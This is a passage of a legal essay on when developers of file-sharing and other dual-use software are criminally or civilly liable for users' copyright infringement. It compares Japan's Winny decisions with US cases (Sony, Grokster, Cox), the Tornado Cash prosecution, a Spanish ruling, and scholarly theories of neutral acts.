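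Prosecutors indicted Storm and another developer, Roman Semenov, in 2023, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update by the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted Storm on August 6, 2025, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

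In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm on those two charges that October (The Block, *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm*, 2026). In late August, with Storm's motion for acquittal still pending, Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for April 26, 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

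Storm was convicted for his own part in running a money transmitting business, so Mayer Brown advises developers and operators of mixers to check whether they need a licence. The two unresolved charges are closer to the Winny case because they concern a developer's responsibility for crimes that others commit with his software. But conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime, so knowing about extensive laundering does not by itself make a developer a conspirator. Article 62 of Japan's Penal Code does not require an agreement, which makes it easier to convict an author in Japan on the basis of knowledge.

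### Does the view have a limit?

The Osaka High Court objected to the Kyoto test mainly because a developer could not tell from it when he would become a criminal. Nobody claimed that releasing the first version of Winny in May 2002 was an offence, but by September 2003 releasing a new version supposedly was. The Kyoto court did not say on what date or with which version this changed, or what share of misuse made the release a crime. It also did not explain how a developer could learn that share, which surveys still disagreed about years later.

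The High Court found the reference to attitude just as unclear. The Kyoto court had relied on Kaneko's private emails to his sister and on an article he posted after the two releases. It had not said whether a supplier's attitude must be visible to the public or at what time a court should judge it.

The High Court also worried about how long a developer could face prosecution. In Japan, the limitation period for aiding a crime starts only when the principal's act ends. A program can circulate for decades, and each new offence by a user could expose the program's author to prosecution again.

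Defenders of the knowledge view have answers to many of these objections. Morita doubts that a court needs to fix a percentage, and criminal law often relies on standards without numbers. Kojima reads the Kyoto judgment as leaving room for acquittal when nearly all the actual use is lawful. Intent also limits liability, because a court judges it at the time of each release. If Kaneko released a version before misuse became common, later misuse would not make that release a crime. The High Court's approach has the same problem of time, because an author it would have convicted for openly recommending infringement would also face open-ended liability.

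These answers work better for Otani's version than for the Kyoto court's. Otani requires a high probability of misuse as a separate, objective condition, so an author who merely knows that somebody will misuse a program commits no crime. But the requirement of intent protects developers less than it seems to. Otani inferred Kaneko's awareness largely from facts that any developer in his position would know, such as the program's features, its open distribution and public reports of misuse, and he inferred acceptance from the continued releases. On that reasoning, once a court finds that misuse was highly probable and publicly reported, a developer who kept releasing new versions will seldom be able to show that he lacked intent.

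## The view that only makers who promote misuse are liable

The Osaka High Court acquitted Kaneko in 2009, although it did not doubt that he had known and accepted that some users would probably infringe copyright. It held that a person who offers value-neutral software on the internet aids his users' crimes only if he recommends it to them solely or mainly for unlawful use.

The US Supreme Court has taken a similar position in civil copyright cases, and a Spanish court has relied partly on the same reasoning. The view appeals to developers because they control what they say about a program, even if they can't control what people do with it.

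### The Osaka High Court's rule

The High Court began by saying that aiding a crime by offering software on the internet was a new type of accessory liability, and that the principle of legality required caution. Under this principle, the state may punish people only for conduct that was already a crime when they did it, so that they can know what to avoid. Article 62 of the Penal Code gives developers little such guidance. As Ogawa points out, it mentions only a person who aids a principal and does not list the acts that count as aiding, so courts have to decide case by case.

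In the court's view, a person who helps through a neutral act, such as an ordinary sale, becomes an accessory if the circumstances show that the recipient is about to commit a crime and the helper knows it. He does not become one if he does not know how the recipient will use the help, or knows only that it could be useful for a crime. On this view, the hardware seller who knows about the planned burglary is guilty, but a seller who assumes that some of his customers are burglars is not.

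The court treated Kaneko like the second seller. He could not find out who had downloaded Winny, what they were doing with it or whether any of them meant to infringe. Users chose for themselves which files to exchange. The court therefore held that he could be an accessory to their crimes only if he had recommended the unlawful use.

The court found that nothing Kaneko had published recommended using Winny for infringement. His website described Winny as file-sharing software that aimed to be both fast and anonymous, disclaimed responsibility for any problems arising from the tests, and carried his warning about illegal files. The evidence least favorable to him was his April 2002 post about the WinMX arrests, which the court weighed against his later reminder to testers and his charging scheme before reaching its conclusion.

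This reading was generous to Kaneko. The discussion thread he used was called "What comes after MX?", and many of its readers had an obvious reason to want anonymity. In September 2003 his site still sent testers to 2channel's download board for the latest news. Ogawa approves of the High Court's rule but thinks a court could have convicted Kaneko under it on a different view of the facts.

Ogawa prefers the rule mainly because it is clear. He considers the Kyoto test circular, because it amounts to saying that supplying a technology is aiding when its use and the supplier's knowledge and attitude make it aiding. He also argues that carmakers would be aiding speeding under the Kyoto test. When he wrote, no road in Japan had a speed limit above 100 kilometres an hour, but every carmaker sold cars that could go faster. Almost every experienced driver had exceeded that speed on a motorway, and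 the carmakers knew this and kept selling. The comparison does not account for how much of each product's use was unlawful.

Ogawa also argues that the rule fits the rest of the Penal Code. Article 61 punishes a person who incites a crime as severely as the one who commits it, while Article 63 gives an accessory a lighter sentence. Ogawa would treat a developer who urges a particular person to infringe as an inciter or joint principal, and a developer who urges the public at large as an accessory. This division leaves out accessories who help without urging. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder need not have urged him to do anything, which is one reason for punishing the lender less than an inciter. Under the Osaka rule, a developer who released software to the public would have been liable as an accessory only for doing something very close to inciting.

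### The video recorder and substantial lawful use

American courts have mostly dealt with the makers of copying tools in civil suits. The US Copyright Act doesn't say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges developed two kinds of secondary liability. Vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Contributory liability, as the lower courts long understood it, applied to someone who knew about the infringement and induced it, caused it or materially contributed to it. Material contribution brought American law close to the knowledge view, and three Supreme Court decisions have since determined how much of that basis for liability remains law.

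The first was *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney had sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They wanted damages and an order to stop Sony from making and selling it, but asked for nothing from the people who used it to copy their films and programmes. The trial court found that most owners used it for time-shifting, which meant recording a programme to watch it once at a later time. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that time-shifting at home was lawful and that selling the machine was not contributory infringement. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

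Stevens took this test from patent law. A patent owner can't stop the sale of an ordinary article merely because some buyers will use it to infringe the patent, since that would give the owner control over a product the patent does not cover. Similarly, the two studios owned only a small part of what American television broadcast, and many other copyright owners, including sports leagues and religious broadcasters, were happy for viewers to record their programmes. An order against Sony would have taken the machine away from those viewers too. The rule therefore protects the maker largely for the sake of the public, regardless of the maker's character.

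The studios relied on *Kalem v. Harper Brothers*, a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*. The Court had held the film's producer liable because it sold the film to distributors, who arranged for cinemas to show it. The studios read this to mean that anyone who supplies the means of infringing and encourages its use through advertising is liable. Stevens replied that the producer in *Kalem* had supplied the copied work itself and advertised the unlawful showings, whereas Sony had sold a general copying machine and had no further contact with the buyers. The trial court had also found no evidence that Sony's advertising had influenced the copying the studios complained about.

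Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought that recording a whole programme to watch at home was not fair use, because the viewer used it for its original purpose and added nothing. The majority's rule depends on which uses are lawful, and if Blackmun had won one more vote on this point, much of the recorder's main use would have counted as infringement.

### Grokster and the evidence of purpose

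The *Sony* decision left some doubt about a maker whose product had lawful uses but who plainly wanted people to infringe with it. That was the situation in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs which, like Winny, passed files between users without a central server. A federal appeals court ruled that *Sony* protected both companies because people could use the programs lawfully and the companies had not known about specific infringements when they could have acted.

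The US Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Justice David Souter wrote that *Sony* stops courts from presuming guilty intent merely because someone distributes a useful product knowing that some people will misuse it, but lets them consider other evidence of intent. Under the Court's rule, which American lawyers call inducement, a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringements if clear statements or other active steps show that object.

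Souter relied on three kinds of evidence. The most important was that both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, which courts were then forcing to stop its users' infringements. By his account, StreamCast gave away a program that worked with Napster's network and advertised it to Napster's users. Its executives counted the songs by certain commercial artists on its network and wanted more copyrighted songs than their competitors had. In one proposed advertisement, StreamCast asked users what they would do when Napster started charging or a court closed it. There was less evidence against Grokster. Its name resembled Napster's, it put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it, and it sent a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music.

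The second kind of evidence was that neither company had tried to develop filters or other ways to reduce infringement. StreamCast had also turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the addresses of people it suspected of monitoring its network. The third kind was that both companies earned their income from advertisements shown while people used the programs, so their income grew with use, most of which was infringing.

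Souter said that a failure to filter could not establish liability without other evidence of intent, and that the advertising income would not have been enough on its own either. Both mattered because the companies' own words and marketing had already shown that they wanted users to infringe copyright.

He added that ordinary parts of distributing a product, such as technical support or updates, do not in themselves create liability. The Kyoto court and Justice Otani both relied heavily on Kaneko's continued release of new versions, which would not have been enough for an American court. It would probably have started with the April 2002 post, because Kaneko, like StreamCast, offered a replacement to the users of a program in legal trouble. But he had no income from Winny's use, he warned people against infringing, and nothing suggests that he tried to increase the number of copyrighted files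 on the network.

The Osaka High Court and the US Supreme Court also differed over the use of private communications as evidence. The High Court required the developer to have recommended misuse on the internet, and it criticised the Kyoto court for relying on Kaneko's emails to his sister. Souter thought it did not matter whether StreamCast's messages had reached any users, because the company's own words were being used to prove its purpose. Internal emails and unused advertisements could therefore count against it. For the Osaka court, promoting misuse was part of the crime, whereas in *Grokster* it was the main way to prove an unlawful purpose. A developer who reveals such a purpose only in private is safer under the Osaka court's approach.

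In *Grokster*, the Court decided only that the evidence against the companies was strong enough for the case to go on, though people often describe the ruling as a finding that they were liable. The Court also declined to say how much lawful use a product must have to be protected under *Sony*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two other justices, thought the two programs might fail that test as well.

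### Cox and the subscribers it knew about

*Grokster* did not settle whether a company is liable if it does not encourage infringement but keeps serving customers after learning that they infringe. Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, was in that position. Record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal music sharing, and in about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for infringement.

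Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice, suspended the connection after further ones and considered ending the service after thirteen. It said this system had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. The record companies pointed out that Cox had ended service for only 32 subscribers for infringement, but for hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. They also quoted employees who resented the notices and did not want to lose the subscribers' money.

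A jury found Cox liable on contributory and vicarious grounds and awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so did not profit directly from infringement. It upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is culpable enough for liability.

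On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes, so Cox was not contributorily liable even though it knew about the infringement and could have done more to stop it.

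The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, concluded in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) that the decision confines contributory liability to these two grounds. It expects copyright owners to find it harder to sue online platforms, including AI companies, over what users do. The law professor Tyler Ochoa was slightly more cautious, writing in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority "seemingly" rejected the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution. His caution is reasonable, because Thomas never discussed that standard by name. But little of that standard seems to remain if intent can be proved in only two ways and supplying a known infringer isn't one of them.

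The record companies relied on a 1998 statute in which Congress protected internet providers from secondary liability for certain infringements if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The companies argued that this protection would be pointless if providers could serve known infringers without any risk of liability. Thomas answered that Congress had created a defence, not a new form of liability, and had said that failing to qualify for it should not count against a provider. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered providers a defence they did not need.

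### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules about fault, and she saw no good reason to exclude the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, if someone gives a man a gun knowing for certain that he will shoot somebody, a court may treat the giver as intending to help, even if the giver would rather nobody was shot.

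Sotomayor gave two examples of providers who would now escape liability. One sells a connection to a company that it knows runs a website containing only pirated works. The other sells a connection to a customer who explains in the shop that his previous provider cut him off after years of piracy. At the hearing, Cox's lawyer had accepted that the statutory protection for providers would no longer have any effect under the rule he proposed. Sotomayor concluded that Cox could now abandon its system of warnings without legal risk.

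She nevertheless sided with Cox because, although it could be nearly certain that somebody would infringe again over a particular connection, it did not know who. A notice identified a connection but not the person who had used it. In a family home, the infringer might be any member of the household or a neighbour with the password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own. Sotomayor compared Cox with the gun manufacturers in a case that Mexico had lost in 2025. They knew that some dealers were selling guns unlawfully, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers.

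She also relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 decision about social media platforms and terrorism. From these cases she concluded that a claim not based on particular offences requires proof of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The record companies had shown only that Cox was indifferent.

*Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann's commentary published the day after the decision, called the disagreement between the justices narrow. Mann read Sotomayor as leaving open liability for a provider that takes active steps to encourage infringement, but the majority's inducement rule already covers such a provider, and neither of Sotomayor's examples involves encouragement. She and the majority disagreed about whether a provider who knows exactly what one customer is planning can be liable without having promoted it, which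 is the same question the hardware seller's case raises.

The Osaka High Court's view of neutral acts is closer to Sotomayor's than to the majority's. The court accepted that someone can be an accessory if he helps a person he knows is about to commit a crime. It required that the developer recommended misuse only where he offered the software to an unknown public. Kaneko would probably have won under either American opinion, because he knew even less about his individual users than Cox knew about its subscribers.

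### A Spanish programmer's defence

Pablo Soto, a Spanish programmer, wrote three file-sharing programs, Blubster, Piolet and Manolito. In 2008 the four largest record companies and Promusicae, the Spanish music producers' association, sued him for more than €13 million, according to La Marea (2014). They also sued three companies, two of which Soto ran alone, and asked for the free and paid versions of the programs to be removed (The 1709 Blog, *Manolito is not next Spanish summer hit*, 2014). Soto won in a Madrid commercial court in 2011. The Madrid Provincial Court also ruled for him on March 31, 2014, and its judgment was final by the end of May.

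The Provincial Court's reasons were close to the American ones. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, says the court considered contributory and vicarious liability. It rejected the first because Soto had not promoted infringement and his websites had clearly advised users to respect copyright. It rejected the second because he neither gained financially from illegal sharing nor intended to. The digital rights group EDRi says in *Madrid Court rules P2P legal in landmark case against record labels* (2014) that the court also found he had no control over what users did with his tools. The judges called his activity neutral and lawful, and said that Article 38 of the Spanish constitution, which protects freedom of enterprise, covered it.

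The case only partly supports the promotion view, because the court also relied on the lack of control and profit. Its finding on profit is questionable, since Soto's programs had paid versions and some buyers presumably wanted to share copyrighted music. One can still defend the finding by distinguishing the price of the software from any gain that depends on a particular infringement. The American appeals court made the same distinction when it treated Cox's flat monthly fee as payment for internet access.

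### Profiting in silence

A rule against promoting misuse is much easier for a developer to follow than a rule based on knowledge of it. She knows what she has said about her program, so she doesn't need to survey its users or guess when the share of misuse has become too large. Promoting misuse is also morally different from only knowing about it, because advertising a program for infringement may attract people who would not otherwise have infringed, and it makes their infringement part of the maker's own plan.

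The line is less clear in practice than in principle. Much of the case in *Grokster* rested on indirect evidence, such as a suggestive product name, links in a newsletter and replies to users who had asked for help playing copyrighted films. Souter inferred the companies' purpose from all of it together. A developer could not easily have predicted which of these would be safe on its own. The Osaka rule has the same problem, since Ogawa accepts that the evidence about Kaneko could have supported either verdict.

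*Cox* may also be harder to apply to new situations if its holding is based on past decisions without applying the principles behind them. Bloomberg Government's commentary *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* attributes that fault to the majority in a 2024 trademark ruling, also by Thomas, and compares *Cox* with it. If *Cox* has the same fault, lower courts will know the two permitted grounds but will have little help deciding, for example, whether removing a filter that users disliked counts as encouraging infringement.

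The more serious objection is that a maker can avoid liability by keeping quiet. Kaneko saw this early on, as his emails to his sister show. StreamCast's executives were less careful and wrote their plans down. Suppose a competitor had offered the same software to the same people and earned the same advertising income, but had kept its hopes out of its emails and marketing. Copyright owners would have lost just as much, but under *Grokster*, neither the income nor the lack of filters would have been enough to prove inducement.

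A maker may not lose many users by staying silent about misuse. When other people promote it for free, as magazines and websites did for Winny, a rule that forbids the maker to promote it prevents little of the harm.

Cox, an established business, could collect monthly fees from subscribers who were the subject of repeated infringement notices without promoting piracy. The contributory claim against it failed because it had not encouraged the infringement, and the vicarious claim failed because a flat fee was not a direct profit from infringement. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on the vicarious claim. As a result, a provider can earn money from customers it knows are infringing without incurring either kind of secondary liability.

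Supporters of the American rule can answer that its other ground for liability covers the worst cases, because a maker who doesn't promote infringement is still liable if the product is tailored to it. But that ground is narrow, because it excludes any product capable of substantial lawful use, even if most people use it unlawfully, and almost any file-sharing program can also distribute books whose copyright has expired.

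A stronger answer from supporters of this view is that honest makers often stay silent too. A researcher who publishes a program without comment looks much like a businessman who says nothing on legal advice. If a court can't tell them apart, it has to hold both liable or neither. In a criminal trial, it should acquit when the evidence leaves room for an innocent explanation. This argument is weaker in a civil case, where nobody faces prison and someone must bear the loss. It is therefore a little odd that the most demanding version of the promotion rule now governs American civil suits, while Japan's highest court refused to adopt such a rule for a criminal offence.

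### Why Japan's Supreme Court rejected the Osaka rule

The Osaka rule lasted a little over two years. In December 2011 the majority of the Supreme Court of Japan held that the High Court had misinterpreted Article 62. It found no sufficient ground for limiting the offence to providers who outwardly recommend unlawful use, no matter how prone the software was to misuse by its nature or how people were actually using it.

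The established definition of an accessory supports the majority, because supplying a tool can be enough even if the supplier says nothing to encourage the crime. Under the Osaka rule, supplying software would have counted only if the supplier also encouraged misuse, but Article 62 contains no such condition. The principle of legality is a good reason to read a vague offence narrowly, but it does not show that liability should depend on whether the supplier recommended misuse.

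The Osaka High Court had limited liability to developers who recommend misuse because a developer can't know what individual strangers intend. This reason is strong when few users break the law, but it weakens as their share grows. If almost everyone who downloads a program uses it to infringe, its author can predict that the next person will probably infringe too, without knowing anything about them. The court's rule would have treated this author the same as one whose program only a handful of people misuse, as long as both programs had some real lawful use and neither author recommended the misuse.

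The court rejected the rule but did not restore Kaneko's conviction, because the majority found that his intent had not been proved. To reach that conclusion, the judges first had to decide what a developer who does not promote misuse must know about his users to become an accessory by releasing a program.

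## The view of Japan's Supreme Court: probable misuse on a large scale, and awareness of it

The four justices in the majority held that a developer who does not promote misuse is not liable merely because he knows that some of his users will break the law. He must know either that somebody is about to commit a particular infringement, or that the people who obtain his program will very probably include too many infringers to count as exceptions.

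### Why a general possibility of misuse is not enough

The majority began with the point that when a program has both lawful and unlawful uses, each user decides how to use it. The judges considered it reasonable, and not unusual, to release unfinished software to everyone for free and improve it on users' advice. They also noted that people may disagree about the value of a new program and that its author has to work quickly. To avoid discouraging such work too much, the majority held that an author is not an accessory merely because his program could be used to infringe copyright, he knew and accepted this, and someone then used it that way.

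Those facts would satisfy the ordinary definition of an accessory, so the majority added a requirement. There must be "specific circumstances" of infringing use that go beyond the general possibility of such use, and the developer must perceive and accept them. Unlike the Osaka rule, this requirement concerns what users are doing and what the developer knows about it.

Older judgments offered little guidance, because most of them concerned help to particular people. Kamei (亀井, 2014) collects them in *Winny事件最高裁決定と「中立的行為」論*, an article on the decision and the theory of neutral acts. In 1932 Japan's highest court held that a poultry dealer was an accessory because he sold gamecocks to the organisers of a gambling den, knowing they wanted the birds for cockfights. In 1970 the Takamatsu High Court convicted an employee of a farmers' cooperative who paid out a deposit knowing that the cooperative's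 head meant to embezzle it. The paperwork was in order, but the court thought the employee had a duty to refuse.

A 1995 case came closer to the Supreme Court's distinction. A bank manager had lent money to a bathhouse that provided premises for prostitution. Such lending was a special offence with a heavier penalty than ordinary aiding. The Osaka High Court upheld his conviction, but explained that he had to know his own borrower sold sex; a general belief that every bathhouse in the district did so would not have been enough.

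The nearest precedent for a product on general sale involved a number-plate cover called the Wizard, which made it hard for speed cameras to photograph the plate. In 2000 the Osaka District Court found the head of the company that sold it guilty as an accessory to two customers' speeding. The judgment did not explain how much he had to know about the customers. None of the three courts in the Winny case cited any of these decisions.

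### Two alternative routes to liability

In the simpler case, a provider is liable as an accessory if he releases the program while perceiving and accepting that someone is about to use it to commit a specific infringement, and that infringement takes place.

The other route to liability concerns widespread misuse. A court must find a high probability that more than an exceptional minority of those who obtain the program will use it to infringe, based on the nature of the program, how people are actually using it, how the provider supplies it and any other relevant circumstances. The provider must be aware of that high probability and accept it when he releases the program, and somebody must then use the program to infringe.

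The Japanese text of the Supreme Court's decision makes the two routes alternatives, although the court's official English translation joins them with "and", as if a developer had to satisfy both. The judges' reasoning confirms that they are alternatives, because the judges first found that Kaneko plainly knew of no specific plan and then considered widespread misuse. If both routes had been necessary, the case would have ended at the first finding. *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case*, a short English note by the criminal lawyer Shimada (2012), also presents the routes as "either" one "or" the other.

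The translation also makes the threshold for widespread misuse sound higher than it is. It refers to "a wide range of persons" whose use "cannot be tolerated as exceptional". The Japanese phrase, which does not mention a wide range or tolerance, means only that there are too many likely infringers to call them exceptional.

The requirement concerns the make-up of the whole group of users, so it is not enough that at least one of them is almost certain to infringe. The developer's belief must also match the facts. He is not an accessory on this ground if he wrongly believes that most of his users are infringing, or if most of them are and he does not realise it.

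Three invented cases show how the routes differ. In the first, a user writes to a developer that he will put a new film on the network tonight if she fixes a bug in her program. She posts the fixed version and he uploads the film. She is an accessory to that infringement, even if nearly all her other users obey the law and her website warns against infringement.

In the second case, a developer with a million users learns from a reliable survey that 1 percent of them share films unlawfully. She can be practically certain that her next version will reach thousands of infringers. But she knows of no particular user's plan to infringe, and 1 percent is presumably small enough to count as exceptional, so she can release the new version without becoming an accessory. Under the rule that the Korean Supreme Court applied to Soribada, she might well be guilty.

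In the third case, the share in the survey is 40 percent, and the program is as convenient for infringement and as freely available as Winny. The developer reads the survey, believes it and releases a new version the next day, and a user infringes with it. She did not want him to, but she released the program knowing that infringement was highly probable, which would normally count as accepting it. With the survey, prosecutors can prove that she knew, which they could not do in Kaneko's case. She would not be liable for infringements with copies that people downloaded before she read the survey. But if she leaves the old version on her website afterwards, she is probably still supplying it, since the majority described Kaneko as making Winny available continuously.

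### What the judges thought Kaneko knew

The majority applied its test to Kaneko and found that the objective conditions for widespread misuse were met. It relied on much the same facts as Otani did: Winny's convenience for infringers, the estimate that about 40 percent of the files were unauthorised copies, and Kaneko's unrestricted release of the program. The majority therefore did not acquit Kaneko on the ground that releasing Winny was harmless.

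The majority also accepted that Kaneko knew some people would infringe with the versions he released that September, and that their number was growing. But it found insufficient evidence that he knew infringers had become too large a share of users to be called exceptions, or that he perceived and accepted a high probability that such a share would infringe with the new versions. Three facts were evidence against him on this point.

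Winny's developer had announced the program in a discussion thread where many of the people posting were likely to infringe, and he knew that they would read his announcement and progress reports. The majority replied that he seemed partly to be showing off, that other people in the thread had objected to unlawful use, and that he had asked his testers to stay within the law. It concluded that he had not aimed the program at infringers. This is a good answer to the charge that he wanted them as users, but it has less bearing on what he knew, because a developer who reads many posts by likely infringers learns something about his users even if he is not writing for them.

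Kaneko also read magazines that described Winny as safe from arrest. The majority thought that reports in magazines and on websites did not accurately show how people were using the program. He could learn from them that infringement was increasing. But Winny was also convenient for other uses, so the judges would not infer that he knew infringers had reached a share such as 40 percent. This is the majority's strongest answer, because an article full of advice for infringers does not show how many other people use the program lawfully.

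The third fact was that Kaneko had himself downloaded many files that were presumably copyrighted works. The majority considered this weak evidence that he understood the overall pattern of use. What a person finds on a network depends on what he searches for, so Kaneko could not have learned from his downloads what share of the files was unlawful. He must, however, have seen that unlawful copies were plentiful.

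The majority also considered posts in which Kaneko seemed to hope that file sharing would lead to a new business model. Because he assumed that this model would properly protect authors' interests, the majority concluded that the posts did not show that he expected infringement to become the main use of Winny.

The judges cited, in his favour, his warnings and his interest in whether the software would work. They also took the weak anonymity of Winny 2's bulletin board as a sign that anonymity was not his only focus. These are good reasons to doubt that he wanted people to infringe, but weaker evidence about what he knew. Still, a programmer absorbed in making a network run may pay little attention to what people send over it.

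The three facts against him are stronger together than separately. If a developer reads posts by likely infringers, sees magazines recommend his program to them and finds many unlawful copies on the network, he has several signs that misuse is common. It is harder to say whether these signs prove he knew that infringers were more than exceptional, though Otani thought they did. The majority did not discuss the police statement that the High Court had excluded.

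### Theories of neutral acts

Scholars had long tried to explain when a person who gives ordinary help becomes an accessory to a crime. The Court's majority adopted none of their theories, but the theories help explain its choice. Itayama surveys them, starting with the example of a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver to a man planning a burglary.

Jakobs would acquit the shopkeeper even if he knows of the planned burglary. His test is whether the help would make sense without the crime. Selling an ordinary screwdriver would, because the shopkeeper earns the price whatever the buyer does with it. But if he sells a special screwdriver suited to break-ins, he is an accessory, because the sale makes sense only because of the burglary. On this theory Kaneko would have had a strong defence regardless of what he knew, because releasing Winny made sense as an experiment and as a service to lawful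 users.

Toyota, who uses a test of special fit, also considers the act before the helper's state of mind. Itayama explains that Toyota would acquit the seller of an ordinary screwdriver but convict someone who makes a special key at a burglar's request. Toyota makes an exception for someone who hands a weapon to a person in the middle of a fight. Jakobs and Toyota ask similar questions, but they might disagree about Winny, since Toyota had earlier concluded that its anonymity was specially suited to infringement.

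Shimada proposes to solve the problem through causation, by asking whether the help made the crime more likely. If the shop next door would innocently have sold the burglar the same screwdriver, the sale added little or no danger. But a shopkeeper can't argue that another accomplice would have supplied the tool, because Shimada does not let a helper rely on other people's future crimes. Under this approach, a court might have to ask whether the two users would have infringed through WinMX if Kaneko had not released his new versions, and whether WinMX would have served them as well. Itayama objects that such imagined alternatives are too uncertain to decide a person's guilt.

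The German scholar Claus Roxin gives more weight to knowledge. In his view, a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver knowing for certain that the buyer will commit a burglary is an accessory if the buyer wants it only for that purpose. A baker who delivers bread to a brothel is not an accessory, even if he knows what goes on there, because the people who work there need to eat anyway. A seller who only suspects a crime may normally trust other people not to commit one. He cannot rely on that trust if the buyer is visibly inclined to commit a crime, as when a man comes in from a street fight and asks for a hammer.

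The Japanese scholar Magata (曲田) reaches similar results by a different argument. He thinks accessories deserve punishment partly because they set an example that the community finds intolerable. Someone who knows of a criminal plan and gives direct help usually sets such an example, but someone who is unsure usually does not. Magata would also convict an unsure helper, however, if criminal use was objectively very probable and the helper knew the facts that made it so. His example is a bystander who lends a bat to a man in the middle of a fight.

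Magata's theory comes closest of these to the Supreme Court's test. He would generally convict a helper who knows of a definite plan, but an unsure helper only when misuse is highly probable and the helper knows why. He adds that when a program is released to the public, a court must consider the users as a whole, because the developer's certainty that some will misuse the program does not determine how the public would regard the release. Critics object that the public's impression of an act is too remote from actual harm to determine whether the act is a crime.

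Kamei doubts that the case should count as a precedent on neutral acts. The judges did not treat Winny's neutrality as sufficient reason for a special rule, and he approves, because lawyers use "neutral" in several senses. He cites Ishii's complaint that people often call something neutral only after deciding that the law should not punish it. Kamei considers the case unusual because Kaneko supplied Winny to everyone at once.

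This affects how widely the decision applies. The majority wrote about newly developed software, but Toyota sees no reason to limit the test to it and would apply it to any dual-use tool that someone supplies to the public in this way. Kamei goes further and would require that misuse be more than exceptional whenever someone offers a tool to unspecified members of the public, even if the tool is not neutral. He adds that this would make little practical difference for a tool with only unlawful uses, since anyone who uses it will use it unlawfully.

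### Why one user's crime depends on the others

Toyota treats the supplier as a "centre of danger" to try to justify making liability for one user's crime depend on what the other users are doing.

Toyota takes the idea from disputes over whether copyright owners can obtain orders against people who contribute to infringement indirectly. Suing each user of a copying system may cost more than it is worth, so an owner would rather stop the supplier of the system. Toyota acknowledges that a reason for such an order isn't automatically a reason for punishment, so he looks for support in the criminal law on obscene material. Japan punishes people who distribute it but not people who receive it, although both take part in the same harm. In Toyota's view, this is because distributors deal repeatedly with an unspecified public and are therefore at the centre of the danger.

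In the same way, he argues, a developer becomes a centre of danger only when enough of the people around him are likely to commit crimes with his program, even though the program helps each offender just as much when there are only a few.

The comparison with obscene material is helpful but incomplete, because obscenity law punishes the distributor instead of the recipients, whereas Winny's users had committed crimes themselves. As Toyota points out, a supplier like Kaneko also differs in contributing to the harm only indirectly. He thinks treating the supplier as an accessory, with a lighter sentence, takes enough account of this.

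Kamei accepts Shimada's simpler explanation that when it is highly probable that more than an exceptional share of recipients will infringe, the danger is as great as when one known person is about to do so. This fits the majority's two routes, because widespread misuse then substitutes for a known plan. But a developer who knows that 40 percent of his users infringe still doesn't know whether any given user will. The two dangers are equal only if one considers the release as a whole, which Toyota's argument is meant to justify.

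### How many infringers are too many?

The majority treated an infringing share of about 40 percent as more than exceptional, but it set no minimum. That figure was also an estimate of the share of files, although the test concerns the share of users. The Osaka High Court's complaint that the Kyoto test gave developers no clear threshold therefore applies to the new test too.

Commentators have interpreted the phrase in different ways. Yano, a research official at the Supreme Court, suggested that the judges had no fixed percentage in mind. In his view, a court should consider the program and how its author supplies it, and ask whether misuse has reached a level that society cannot ignore. Shimada would ask whether the harm can still be blamed entirely on the unlawful users. Nagai reads the phrase more literally, as meaning a certain number of infringers, or more than a tiny number.

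Toyota warns against the literal reading because it would excuse developers only when misuse was rare. He would instead require enough likely infringers to make the supplier a centre of danger. He thinks this would better avoid unduly discouraging developers and better serve the Copyright Act's aim of allowing fair use of cultural works. But even on his reading, the 40 percent estimate satisfied the objective part of the test.

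These readings could lead to different results for the developer with a million users, 1 percent of whom infringe. Yano thinks both the number and the proportion of infringers matter, and society might find 10,000 infringers hard to ignore. On Toyota's reading, 1 percent would probably not make the developer a centre of danger. If a court followed Yano, she could become liable as her program grew more popular, even if her users were no more likely to infringe than before.

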